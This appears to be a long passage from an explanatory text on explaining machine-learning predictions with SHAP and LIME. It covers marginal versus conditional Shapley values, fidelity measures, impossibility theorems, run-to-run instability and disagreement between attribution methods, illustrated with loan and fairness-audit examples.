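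Suppose a model adds two inputs, each of which is either 1 or 2, and someone has a 2 for both. If 90% of people have a 2 for the first input but only 10% do for the second, the attributions are 0.1 and 0.9, although the model treats the inputs identically. Sundararajan and Najmi give this example and regard the result as a failure of symmetry. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, disagree, because the more unusual value does more to explain why this output differs from the average. Their answer is convincing if the reader knows that SHAP explains a difference from an average, but someone who reads the numbers as a description of the model's formula would be misled.

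Marginal methods also differ in how they draw the absent values. Kernel SHAP takes them all from the same background row, which keeps them consistent with one another but not with the present values. An older method, Quantitative Input Influence, draws each absent value separately. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate the difference with a model that multiplies two inputs, which are either both 0 or both 1, with equal probability. The average output is 0.5 if both values come from the same row, but 0.25 if they are drawn separately. This average is φ₀, so the choice of method also changes the total that the features divide.

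### A feature and its exact copy

The difference between marginal and conditional values is clearest when two features carry the same information. Suppose a model outputs its first input, f = x₁, and the second input, x₂, is always a copy of the first. Both inputs average 0 and equal 1 for the person whose prediction we are explaining.

| Features present | Marginal v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
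| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Only the third row differs. The marginal method fills in x₁ from the background data, where it averages 0. The conditional method fills in x₁ = 1, because anyone with x₂ = 1 also has x₁ = 1, so the output must be 1. Averaging over the two orders gives marginal attributions of 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, and conditional attributions of 0.5 for each.

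Janzing and colleagues use a version of this case, with inputs of 0 or 1, to argue against conditional values. They say x₂ should get no credit because the model never uses it. But marginal values also have a weakness, because they can differ between models that give the same output for every real person. The two inputs are always equal in real data, so f = x₂ and f = 3x₁ − 2x₂ give the same outputs there as the original model. The marginal attributions are 1 and 0 for the original model, 0 and 1 for f = x₂, and 3 and −2 for f = 3x₁ − 2x₂. They differ because the marginal method also evaluates the models on unequal inputs, which no real person has. The conditional attributions are 0.5 and 0.5 for all three models.

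Both sets of attributions are Shapley values, because the uniqueness theorem applies only once v is fixed. Given a table of outputs for every coalition, only one way of dividing the total has the required properties, but the theorem doesn't determine how to fill in the table. Lundberg and Lee state this condition in their result, which holds "for a given simplified input mapping". Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that, because there are so many ways to fill in the table, the uniqueness result gives no meaningful reason to prefer any one of them.

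Giving x₂ a value of 0.5 doesn't break Shapley's original rule that a player who contributes nothing gets nothing. Janzing and colleagues point out that the rule applies to v, not to the model f. In the conditional column of the table, x₂ contributes to v because adding it to an empty coalition raises v from 0 to 1.

Marginal and conditional SHAP values are the same if the features are independent. But in a loan application, age, income, debt and years in a job are likely to be related, so the two kinds of value can differ.

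### The dispute over the two value functions

The disagreement goes back to the paper that introduced SHAP, in which Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values by the conditional method. Conditional averages are hard to compute, so they assumed that the features were independent, and under that assumption Kernel SHAP computes marginal values. Researchers have since disagreed about whether the definition or the calculation was the mistake.

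Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, treated the conditional Shapley values as the true ones. They warned that assuming features are independent "may give very wrong explanations", even for a simple linear model, and extended Kernel SHAP to handle dependent features. In their examples, the extended method came closer to the conditional values.

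Janzing and colleagues took the opposite view, arguing that an explanation of an algorithm should describe what happens when someone changes its inputs. Typing a different income into the bank's software doesn't change the age in the next box, even if income and age are related in the population. The average output after such a change is therefore the marginal average. On this view, Kernel SHAP was already right, and attempts to improve it by estimating conditional averages were misguided.

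They supported the argument with experiments on linear models, in which the marginal values had much smaller errors. But they measured error against the feature's weight times its distance from its average, which is exactly the marginal value for a linear model. Aas and colleagues had similarly used conditional values as their standard. Each experiment shows how well a method computes the quantity the researchers preferred, and neither can settle which quantity is right.

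Sundararajan and Najmi tested conditional values on records of 442 diabetes patients. Their linear model used only three of the ten features: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. Conditional values nevertheless gave credit to the other seven. They warn that such a result in a fairness analysis could lead someone to believe that a model depends on a characteristic it never uses.

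They also found that the results depended heavily on how they estimated the conditional averages. If no other patient has exactly the same value for any feature, fixing a single feature leaves only the patient in question to average over. Whichever feature joins first then gets all the credit, so all ten end up with equal attributions. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data was enough to cause this. Counting near matches as well as exact ones helped, but the attributions then depended on how near a match had to be. This sensitivity comes from using the raw data directly, and a better statistical model of the features could reduce it. But unused features can still get credit even when the conditional averages are perfectly accurate, as in the example of the exact copy.

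Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two a "catch-22". They object to marginal values because these depend on the model's outputs for inputs unlike any in its training data. For example, if one feature is always the product of two others, replacing it with a background value almost always produces an impossible input. Slack and colleagues exploited this weakness.

Kumar and colleagues object to conditional values because someone has to decide which features to include, and that choice changes the attributions even when the model's behaviour stays the same. Suppose the outputs in the two-feature loan example are conditional values, and the bank adds a second record of savings that always equals the first. By their formulas, income's attribution rises from 0.40 to 0.47. Each savings record gets about 0.12, so the total attribution for savings falls from 0.30 to 0.23. They point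 out that if one of two duplicate features were a protected attribute, two fairness audits of the same model could produce different numbers, depending on whether they included the duplicate.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) recommends marginal values for understanding a particular model and conditional values for using a model to learn about the world. Scott Lundberg, who co-invented SHAP, co-wrote the paper.

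Researchers trained a linear model of default on loans from LendingClub, an online lender. For each applicant, they ranked the features by marginal SHAP value and again by conditional SHAP value, then followed each ranking, changing up to ten features to their averages one at a time. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking, because the conditional ranking included features that the model hardly used. The researchers acknowledge that the marginal ranking was bound to do well, since a feature's marginal SHAP value in a linear model is the change in output from moving that feature to its average.

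Their other test used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. They simulated drug responses that depended on 40 of the genes, fitted a model that selects a few genes from each related group, and checked whether ranking genes by conditional or marginal values found more of the 40. The conditional ranking did better because it gave credit to related genes that the model had not selected. But marginal values worked about as well with another type of linear model, which spreads its weights across related genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours. So the case for conditional values in science is weaker than the first comparison suggests, at least for linear models.

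Researchers still have not agreed on whether to use marginal or conditional values. *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for conditional values, says that marginal values can mislead when features are strongly related. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls conditional values standard. But *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of popular software such as Tree SHAP use marginal values by default. The SHAP library's documentation says that Tree SHAP uses marginal values whenever the user supplies background data, and otherwise relies on the number of training examples that followed each branch. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) describes the method based on these counts as an imperfect estimate of conditional values. Two people who run Tree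 SHAP on the same model may therefore get different kinds of SHAP value if only one supplies background data.

A third approach uses knowledge of what causes what. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) accounts for how changing one feature would change other features in the real world, as well as the model's output. A related method, asymmetric Shapley values, counts only the orders in which causes join before their effects. In the example of the exact copy, whichever of x₁ and x₂ causes the other gets all the credit. The method might suit cases where a person's sex affects their employment history, but the auditor then has to defend a causal claim. Kumar and colleagues consider this sensitivity to prior knowledge a significant limitation.

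### Choosing a value function for an audit

An auditor who wants to know whether a lender's model directly uses sex should ask for marginal SHAP values. If changing the entry for sex never changes the model's output, the exact marginal value for sex is zero. But a dishonest lender can distort marginal values by choosing what the model outputs for impossible applicants.

Conditional values are more useful for finding proxies. Chen and colleagues demonstrated this with health survey data from 25,535 people. They trained a model to predict death within five years without using body mass index, then included it in the explanation. Body mass index received credit because it was related to waist circumference and other features that the model did use. An auditor with separate data on applicants' sex could include sex in an explanation in the same way when the application form omits it, although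 ordinary SHAP software doesn't support this.

Such a result would not show that the lender's model discriminates. Sex would get credit if it were related to any feature that affects the output, including one that the lender may lawfully use. The auditor would also have to estimate how the features are related, and an error in that estimate could change the attribution. Chen and colleagues note simpler ways to find proxies, such as checking which features correlate with the protected attribute.

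## How well does the simple model match the complex one?

An attribution is informative only to the extent that the surrogate matches the model. Local fidelity is how closely the two match near the explained input. Researchers measure it in several ways, and an explanation can do well on one measure and badly on another.

### Measuring local fidelity

The LIME software reports a weighted R²:

R² = 1 − [ Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² ] / [ Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − f̄)² ]

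Here f̄ is the weighted average of the model's outputs for the perturbed inputs. The numerator is the surrogate's weighted squared error, and the denominator is the same error for a constant prediction of f̄. An R² of 0 means the surrogate does no better than that constant.

The software calculates R² on the perturbed inputs, many of them unrealistic, so a high value is weak evidence that the surrogate matches the model for real applicants. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, write that, as far as they know, LIME implementations don't set aside any perturbed inputs for testing, so a surrogate can overfit a small sample. R² also measures error relative to how much the model's output varies, so tiny errors can produce a low value where the output barely changes. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, also use an absolute measure, 1 / (1 + mean squared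 error), which avoids this problem but is very lenient. A surrogate that is wrong by 0.2 on every input still scores 0.96.

*Recall* is the share of the features a model uses that also appear in the explanation. Measuring it requires a model whose workings are already known, which rules out most models people want to explain. Recall also ignores the sign and size of each attribution and doesn't penalize an explanation for including features the model never uses.

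A *deletion test* removes the features with the largest attributions and measures how much the model's output changes. Deleting "Host" and "NNTP" from the newsgroup message was a small deletion test. The test works on any black-box model, but the result depends on what replaces the deleted features, which favours explanation methods that use the same replacement. Deleting features one at a time can also miss important ones. If a bank approves anyone with either a high salary or large savings, an applicant with both would still be approved after losing either one.

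### LIME's early results on text

The best early evidence for LIME is a recall test. Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees to label book and DVD reviews as positive or negative using at most ten words from each review. They then generated ten-word explanations with LIME, which recovered over 90% of the words the classifiers used, for both kinds of classifier and both sets of reviews. A method that removed one word at a time did much worse on the decision trees, because removing one word often left the prediction unchanged.

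The conditions suited LIME because each explanation could include every word the classifier could use, and both LIME and the classifiers used the words in a review but ignored their order. The result shows that LIME can find the right features when there are only a few, but not that it would do so when a model uses hundreds.

In another test, Ribeiro and colleagues used classifiers that are harder to read, including a forest of 1,000 trees. They labelled a random quarter of the words "untrustworthy" and checked whether removing those words changed the classifier's prediction and whether it changed the surrogate's. LIME identified the trustworthy predictions better than the three alternatives for all four kinds of classifier. This is closer to testing fidelity on a real black box, but it checks only whether the predicted class changes, not how much the probability moves.

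### Tabular LIME on a linear model

A linear model should be the easiest kind to explain, because the surrogate is linear too. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg worked out how LIME explains a linear model. They simplified the method by assuming bell-curve data with the same spread in every column, measuring distance between actual values, and leaving out the complexity penalty.

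They proved that, with enough perturbed inputs, each attribution is close to a multiple of the feature's *partial derivative*, the rate at which the model's output changes as that feature rises. A feature that the model doesn't use gets an attribution of about zero, so to this extent LIME finds the right features.

LIME's attributions for a linear model are multiples of the model's coefficients, but the multiple differs from feature to feature. Garreau and von Luxburg ran LIME on the model f = 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight more features that the model ignored. The attributions were about 11.4 for x₁ and −4.1 for x₂, although the model's coefficients for them are equal in size. They advise readers not to take the size of the attributions too seriously. When they changed the kernel width from 1 to 0.53, the attribution for x₂ disappeared, while the one for x₁ remained clear.

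This happens because LIME compares copies inside the person's bin with copies outside it. The kernel shifts the weighted centre of the copies towards the person, by an amount that depends on the kernel's width. For some people, a certain width puts this centre exactly in the middle of the bin. The average value inside the bin then equals the average outside, so a linear model has the same average output for both groups, and the surrogate shows no difference between them.

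They also showed that the surrogate's output for the explained input generally differs from the model's. Using more perturbed inputs doesn't remove this error, because it comes from the method and not from random sampling.

Garreau and von Luxburg's *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* repeats the analysis with the software's default settings, except for feature selection. For a linear model, the attribution no longer depends on the kernel width. It equals the feature's weight times the difference between the feature's average value in the person's bin and its average across the other bins. The choice of how many bins to use can now reduce a feature's attribution to zero.

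Suppose a feature is spread evenly from −10 to 10, and the person's value is just above 0. With four bins, the bin averages are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. The person is in the third bin, whose average is 3.33 above the −0.83 average of the other three, so the attribution is 3.33 times the feature's weight. With five bins, the averages are −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8. The person is now in the middle bin, and the other four also average 0, so the attribution is 0 whatever the feature's weight. In a simulation with ten features, switching from four bins to five brought all ten attributions close to zero.

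The same paper proves that LIME gives zero, apart from sampling noise, to features the model doesn't use, even when the model isn't linear. But the five-bin example shows that a zero from LIME, like a zero from SHAP, doesn't prove that the model ignores the feature.

### False signals from tree models

Garreau and von Luxburg found a different problem with LIME's explanations of models made of decision trees. A tree divides the possible inputs into rectangular regions and gives one output for each. LIME can assign a large attribution to a feature because of a region far from the person whose prediction it is explaining.

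Suppose a model outputs 1, meaning "refuse", for applicants whose income is in the second quartile and whose debt is in the top quartile, and 0 for everyone else. For an applicant with a second-quartile income but very little debt, the model outputs 0, and would do so at any income.

Because LIME draws income and debt separately, a copy in the applicant's income bin has a one-in-four chance of landing in the top debt quartile, where the model outputs 1. Copies in other income bins always get 0. Income therefore gets an attribution of +0.25 if all copies have equal weight, and +0.22 at the default kernel width. Changing this applicant's income would make no difference to the output, but the attribution makes it look as if their income counts against them.

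SHAP only partly avoids the problem because, like LIME, it averages over people whose debts are much higher than this applicant's. If the 16 combinations of quartiles are equally common in the background data, income gets a SHAP value of +0.09.

Garreau and von Luxburg say these false signals are less visible in models with many features, because a person is less likely to line up with a distant region. They suggest that measuring distance by actual values, instead of by the number of differing bins, might also help.

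### Distant copies of images

On images, the perturbed inputs are often far from the original. Tan and colleagues found that LIME's altered copies of photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, were typically about 0.7 times the photograph's *norm* (its distance from an all-black image) away from the original. A simple calculation gives a similar figure, since each patch has a 50% chance of being off, and blacking out half of an evenly bright picture moves it by √0.5, or about 0.71, of its norm.

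A narrow kernel is supposed to correct for this, but it gives the altered copies almost no weight. Tan and colleagues calculate that at a kernel width of 0.25, a copy of a 20-patch picture has a weight of about one in ten million if it is missing one patch and about 10⁻⁷⁰ if it is missing half. The errors then count for so little that the penalty on large attributions dominates, and the surrogate becomes almost constant. With 2,048 copies per image, its R² was close to zero at widths of 0.25 and 0.5.

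These weights depend heavily on how the method measures distance. Tan and colleagues' formula counts missing patches. Under the cosine distance that the LIME software uses for text, a copy missing half its parts still has a weight of about 0.5. Tan and colleagues' near-zero results therefore show the risk of combining a narrow kernel with distant copies, and may not apply to every LIME explanation of an image.

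Their alternative, GLIME, generates copies that are close to the original from the start, for example by adding a little random noise to it. This gave a higher R² and more repeatable explanations than LIME. It also tests how the model responds when the picture changes slightly, instead of when parts of it disappear.

### Recent comparisons on tables

*ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on 18 neural networks, three for each of six public data sets, including credit defaults and personal incomes. LIME's R² averaged 0.50 but ranged from 0.03 for one network trained on forest-cover data to 0.95 for one trained on incomes. Anyone relying on LIME therefore has to check its fidelity on the particular model. GLIME also averaged 0.50, so its advantage on images did not carry over to these tables.

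Their own method, ABLE, focuses on the *decision boundary*, where the model switches from one class to another. It finds pairs of very similar inputs on opposite sides of the boundary and fits a simple classifier to them. The most faithful of its four versions had an average R² of 0.91. On 16 of the 18 networks, at least one version beat every rival method. Three of the versions need the model's gradients. The fourth needs only queries and had an average R² of 0.83.

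Khadka and colleagues scored each method on a different kind of neighbourhood, so the scores are not directly comparable. They scored ABLE on inputs within 0.2 of the original, with each feature scaled to a standard deviation of 1, whereas LIME's copies spread across the whole data set. Most smooth curves look straight over a short enough distance, so part of ABLE's advantage may come from an easier test. Widening ABLE's radius from 0.2 to 1.0 reduced its average R² only from 0.908 to 0.890, but even the wider neighbourhood is much smaller than LIME's.

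### What an additive formula leaves out

Better sampling can't fix every mismatch. The loan model with two features has only four possible inputs, and a single formula gives all its outputs exactly:

f = 0.2 + 0.2A + 0.1B + 0.4AB

A is 1 when income is present, and B is 1 when savings are present. The last term is the *interaction*, 0.4 that the model adds only when the applicant has both. An additive explanation has no such term, so it must assign the 0.4 to its other terms. SHAP gives half to each feature, raising income from 0.2 to 0.4 and savings from 0.1 to 0.3. LIME with the σ² = 1 kernel adds 0.29 to each, so it counts part of the interaction twice.

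The reader can't reverse this step. Another model, f = 0.2 + 0.4A + 0.3B, has no interaction but gives the same output and SHAP values as the first model for an applicant with both income and savings. For someone with income alone, the first model outputs 0.4 and the second 0.6. A bank that approved anyone above 0.5 would refuse this person under the first model and approve them under the second.

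The amount of information lost grows quickly with the number of features. A model with ten features has 1,024 coalitions, each with its own output, but the explanation contains only 11 numbers, including φ₀.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions with just one group of correlated features, and proposes attributions to groups of features instead. In the loan example, a single attribution of 0.7 to income and savings together would be correct, but the applicant would not learn what either one does alone.

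### When SHAP does no better than guessing

People often use an attribution to predict what would happen if a feature changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that such predictions can be no better than guessing. They cite a study of clinical trials that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measured survival benefit. Their theorem shows that such an inference is unsafe without further assumptions.

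The theorem covers methods that are both *complete* and *linear*, including SHAP. A complete method has local accuracy, with φ₀ equal to the model's average output over the background data. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function.

The theorem also assumes that the feature takes a continuous range of values, with some background examples outside the range the user is asking about. And the family of possible models must be flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with a simple piecewise linear shape outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough, but linear models aren't.

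Suppose two models predict default from income alone. Both output 0.40 for an applicant who earns $35,000, and both have an average output of 0.30. Completeness then requires the attribution for income to be +0.10 in both cases. But between $30,000 and $40,000, one model predicts less risk as income rises and the other predicts more. The attribution therefore doesn't tell the applicant whether a raise would lower the predicted risk.

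Conversely, two models can behave identically between $30,000 and $40,000 but get different attributions because their average predictions differ. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

Bilodeau and colleagues express the result in the language of medical tests. Suppose a user has some rule for reading attributions, such as "a positive number means that the output rises with the feature". The rule's *sensitivity* is the probability that it detects the behaviour when it is there, and its *specificity* is the probability that it correctly reports that the behaviour is absent. For any rule that uses only the attributions, the theorem gives:

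specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5, so it already reaches this limit.

The theorem limits what a user can infer from SHAP's values, even though SHAP has both of the properties the theorem concerns. Sarpong and Commey therefore overstate it when they summarize it as showing that no attribution method can have a small set of reasonable properties all at once. The theorem also describes only how each rule for making these inferences performs on the model where it does worst. The rules might do better on trained models, and Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't rule this out.

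They therefore also studied average cases. In one family of very simple models, f(x) = axⁿ − x with the coefficient a drawn at random, the sign of the attribution at x = 1 was wrong between a quarter and half of the time, provided the background data met a certain condition.

They then trained neural networks on eight standard data sets. For each feature, they moved its value up and down by 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. SHAP was close to random guessing at predicting whether raising the feature would raise the output and at detecting whether the output was sensitive to it. LIME and gradient-based methods sometimes did better on the simpler tables, but on images every method did about as well as guessing.

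### No single best approximation

The theorem doesn't cover LIME, whose attributions need not add up to the model's output. Han and colleagues prove a different limit that applies to both methods. They show that LIME, Kernel SHAP and six other methods fit a simple model to a complex one, and differ only in the neighbourhood they use and how they measure error.

Their theorem compares an explanation with the surrogate of the same type whose largest error over all inputs is as small as possible. If that error is d, then however well the explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its largest error is at least d.

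In the two-feature loan model, an additive surrogate's four errors must add up to at least 0.4, so at least one of them is 0.1 or more. Three surrogates for this model show how the ranking depends on the neighbourhood:

| Surrogate | R² with equal weights | R² with the σ² = 1 kernel |
|---|---|---|
| LIME with equal weights | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| LIME with the σ² = 1 kernel | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| SHAP | 0.72 | 0.81 |

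Each version of LIME scores best under the weights it was fitted with. SHAP comes last in both columns because it has to match the model exactly in two of the four cases, which leaves all the error in the other two. A claim that one method is more faithful than another is therefore incomplete without specifying the neighbourhood, and this applies to ABLE's results too.

### Rankings that mislead

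Many readers ignore the exact numbers and look only at which features rank highest. Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva showed that Shapley values can get this order wrong as well. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. An irrelevant feature can have a larger Shapley value than a relevant one.

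Suppose a model rates applicants' risk from 0 to 4 and gives a 1 to everyone with a guarantor. Applicants without a guarantor get 0 if they own a home and 4 if they don't. The four combinations of guarantor and home ownership are equally common, so the average rating is 1.5.

An applicant with a guarantor and a home gets a rating of 1. The guarantor alone determines this rating, which would be 1 with or without the home. But the SHAP values are 0 for the guarantor and −0.5 for the home. Adding the guarantor first lowers the expected rating from 1.5 to 1, and adding the home then changes nothing. Adding the home first lowers the expected rating to 0.5, and adding the guarantor then raises it to 1. The guarantor's two contributions, −0.5 and +0.5, average to 0.

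SHAP's arithmetic is correct here. Its values divide up the difference between this rating and the average, and knowing that someone owns a home does lower the expected rating. But an applicant who used these values to find out what their own rating depends on would get the wrong answer.

When features are correlated, training can produce several equally accurate models that depend on different features from the same correlated group. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can then be faithful to each model, stay the same across all of them and still put every feature in order. A lender that retrains its model might therefore have to report a new main reason for its refusals, even if the model's accuracy hasn't changed.

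### The question and the type of model

Explanations can still be useful despite these negative results, but only for particular questions or types of model. Bilodeau and colleagues note that most attribution methods identify a linear model correctly. They also prove that the gradient can reliably detect whether a model responds to a sufficiently small change in a feature. SHAP can fail at this task because its values also depend on the model's outputs far from the input being explained.

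If the black box is itself a simple model of the kind used as a surrogate, d is zero and one explanation can be right everywhere. Han and colleagues use this case as a test, arguing that a good method should recover the black box exactly. LIME's quartile bins make this harder for tabular data, because changing the number of bins can remove a feature from the explanation even when the black box is linear.

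For more complex models, *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that a single local explanation reveals nothing definite about the model unless someone also vouches that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable for nearby inputs. The paper also argues that current methods would probably not be appropriate under the European Union's AI Act. In an audit, the developer would vouch for the model, so the auditor would need a way to check the claim.

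Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly to find out. An applicant who wonders whether an extra $5,000 of income would help needs the model's output at that income rather than an attribution. An auditor can change only the entry for sex on many real applications and count how often the decision changes. This takes one extra query per application and no surrogate, but it would not reveal whether the model uses another feature as a proxy for sex.

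## Why do repeated runs and rival methods give different explanations?

Explanations of a prediction can differ for three reasons. LIME and Kernel SHAP draw random samples, so a second run on the same input can give different attributions. A tiny change to the input can alter the explanation much more than it alters the prediction. Two methods can also disagree without any random error because they calculate different quantities. Drawing more samples reduces the random error but doesn't address the other two causes.

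### The same input with a new seed

A *seed* is the number that starts a computer's random number generator. Two LIME runs with the same seed use the same perturbed inputs and give the same explanation, but a new seed produces new perturbed inputs.

In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) measured how much LIME's explanations vary between runs. They trained a forest of 500 decision trees to classify breast tumours as benign or malignant from 30 measurements. They then ran LIME 100 times on one prediction, with 1,000 perturbed inputs per run, and recorded the five features it selected each time. Only three features appeared in all 100 explanations, and their order varied.

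They also measured overlap with the *Jaccard index*, which is the number of features that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either list. Over 20 runs, the average was 0.61 for the top feature, 1.0 for the top two and the top three, 0.66 for the top four and 0.59 for the top five. The same two features therefore always led but sometimes swapped places. The average of 0.61 means one of them came first in 15 of the 20 runs and the other in 5.

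The top three features never varied, so any two lists of four score at least 0.6, even if their fourth features differ. An average of 0.66 therefore means that two runs chose the same fourth feature only about 15% of the time.

LIME was even less stable on a neural network that predicted sepsis from 24 hours of hospital records. Two runs picked the same top feature 37% of the time for one patient and 31% for another. The model had 600 features, which is a lot to rank from only 1,000 perturbed inputs. Zhou and colleagues also attribute the instability to Lasso, which tends to select irrelevant features early. The LIME software uses a different selection rule by default, so its results could be somewhat more or less stable.

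Random sampling is one source of uncertainty in LIME. According to Zhou and colleagues, earlier research also identified the choice of settings and variation in the black box itself. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), one of the first studies to look for the causes of this uncertainty, notes that LIME had highlighted different patches of the same image on different runs.

### Image weights that are almost zero

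Tan and colleagues ran LIME on a photograph with two seeds and 16,384 copies per run, and the Jaccard index between the two explanations was still below 0.4. In a larger test with 100 photographs and ten seeds, the index for the top 20 patches was about 0.4 with more than 2,000 copies. Two lists of 20 with that score share only about 11 patches.

They trace the problem to the proximity kernel. In their formula, a copy with k missing patches has this weight:

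π = exp(−k / σ²)

At a kernel width of 0.25, σ² is 0.0625, so each missing patch lowers the exponent by 16. This is why the weights described earlier are near zero.

The copies with the largest weights are also rare. In a picture with 20 patches, only 21 of the 1,048,576 equally likely copies are missing at most one patch. A run with 16,384 copies has about a 28% chance of drawing at least one of those 21.

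As a result, the penalty on large attributions pushes every attribution towards zero, and their ranking depends on the few closest copies that the run happened to draw.

When Tan and colleagues removed the weights, LIME became more stable at narrow widths. Removing only the penalty helped much less, because a regression with almost no effective data has many solutions that fit about equally well. At a width of 5, neither change made much difference. This explanation may not apply to runs that use cosine distance.

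### Sampling error in Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP also varies between runs whenever it uses a random sample of coalitions instead of all of them.

Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, explained one prediction about a person's income 250 times and compared the results with the true SHAP values. Almost all the error was random variation between runs rather than bias. The variance fell in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of sampled coalitions. They proved this rate for a modified version of Kernel SHAP and found that the original also followed it in their tests.

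The typical error is the square root of the variance, so halving the error takes four times as many coalitions. If the attribution for debt varies by about 0.02 between runs with 2,000 coalitions, reducing this to 0.01 would take 8,000 coalitions, and reducing it to 0.002 would take 200,000.

Covert and Lee found a way to reduce the error with less computation. Each time their method draws a coalition, it also uses the opposite one, which contains exactly the features that the first leaves out. Across four data sets, ordinary Kernel SHAP needed on average about nine times as many samples to reach the same accuracy.

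They also proposed a 95% confidence interval for each attribution and a rule that stops sampling when the largest standard deviation falls below a chosen fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest attributions. The interval covers only the error from sampling coalitions, so if the user also picks the background applicants at random, a new selection can move the attributions outside it.

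### Nearly identical inputs

Two applicants whose incomes differ by $10 would reasonably expect similar explanations. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, tested this by searching near each input x for the input y that gave the largest value of this ratio:

‖e(x) − e(y)‖ / ‖x − y‖

Here e(x) is the list of attributions for x, and the double bars denote the distance between two lists. If the inputs are 0.1 apart and their attributions are 0.3 apart, the ratio is 3.

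In a simple example with two features, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that the LIME and SHAP explanations of a linear classifier were stable, but those of a neural network varied considerably between neighbouring inputs. When they added faint noise to images of handwritten digits, the classifier's predicted probability barely changed, but some explanations, including LIME's, changed dramatically.

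Their search finds the worst case near each input, which may be far from typical. They also don't report holding the random seed fixed, so some of the instability they measured in LIME may come from random sampling. If two LIME runs on the same input differ by 0.05, then comparing two inputs 0.01 apart could give a ratio of 5 even if the change in input had no effect.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that whether an explanation should change sharply when the model does depends on the explanation's purpose. Someone debugging a model needs to see erratic influences, but someone using the model to understand the world needs the influences that hold steady across similar cases. For that second purpose, the explanation may have to be even more stable than the model.

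Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, support the reply with a theorem about SHAP. If the model's output never changes by more than L per unit of distance, then exact SHAP values satisfy:

‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ 2√M · L · ‖x − y‖

M is again the number of features. With four features, an L of 0.5 and inputs 0.1 apart, the two lists of SHAP values can differ by at most 0.2. The full theorem also covers models that are smooth for most but not all pairs of inputs. However, the model must also be smooth when features are missing, and real data provide little evidence about that.

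*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a similar limit on how fast the explanation can change from one input to the next, for a continuous version of LIME. The limit is the model's steepest slope divided by 2σ, where σ is the spread of the perturbed inputs. Halving the spread to make the explanation more local therefore doubles the limit.

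Even so, some instability is a flaw in the explanation method. If LIME's quartile boundary for income is $41,000, applicants earning $40,900 and $41,100 can get different explanations because LIME puts them in different bins, even though the model's output hardly changes between them.

A less stable method can be more accurate. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) tested LIME, SHAP and a third method on two kinds of model simple enough for researchers to calculate each feature's real contribution. LIME appeared to be the least stable of the three, but its attributions were the closest to the real contributions.

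### Rival methods on the same prediction

Methods can disagree even without any randomness. In the two-feature loan model, LIME gave income 0.49 and SHAP gave it 0.40 because they weight the same four combinations of features differently.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied how often explanation methods disagree and what people do about it. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies who used methods such as LIME and SHAP. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree.

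Almost all the interviewees said that attribution sizes from different methods are not comparable. They cared about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs. One gave the example of a refused loan where a past bankruptcy counted towards refusal in one explanation and against refusal in another.

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Suppose one method gives missed payments +0.25, debt +0.12, income −0.05 and years in the job −0.02, and another gives the same features +0.15, +0.20, +0.04 and −0.01. The first four measures below use the top three features, ranked by size, ignoring sign. The last two use all four.

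| Measure | What it calculates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top features in common | 1.00 |
| Rank agreement | Share in common and in the same position | 0.33 |
| Sign agreement | Share in common and with the same sign | 0.67 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 0.00 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the two rankings, from −1 to 1 | 0.80 |
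| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs in the same order | 0.83 |

The same two explanations score anywhere from 0 to 1, so a claim that two methods "agree" means little unless it names the measure.

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods on tables, text and images. They used enough samples that adding more hardly changed the explanations, so random error can't account for much of the disagreement between methods. For a neural network trained on COMPAS records, Kernel SHAP used all 128 coalitions, so it had no sampling error. Even so, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants, meaning that features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other.

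Feature agreement was higher on these records, but it is a weak test here because it compares the top five of only seven features. Any two lists must share at least three features, and two random lists would score 0.71 on average.

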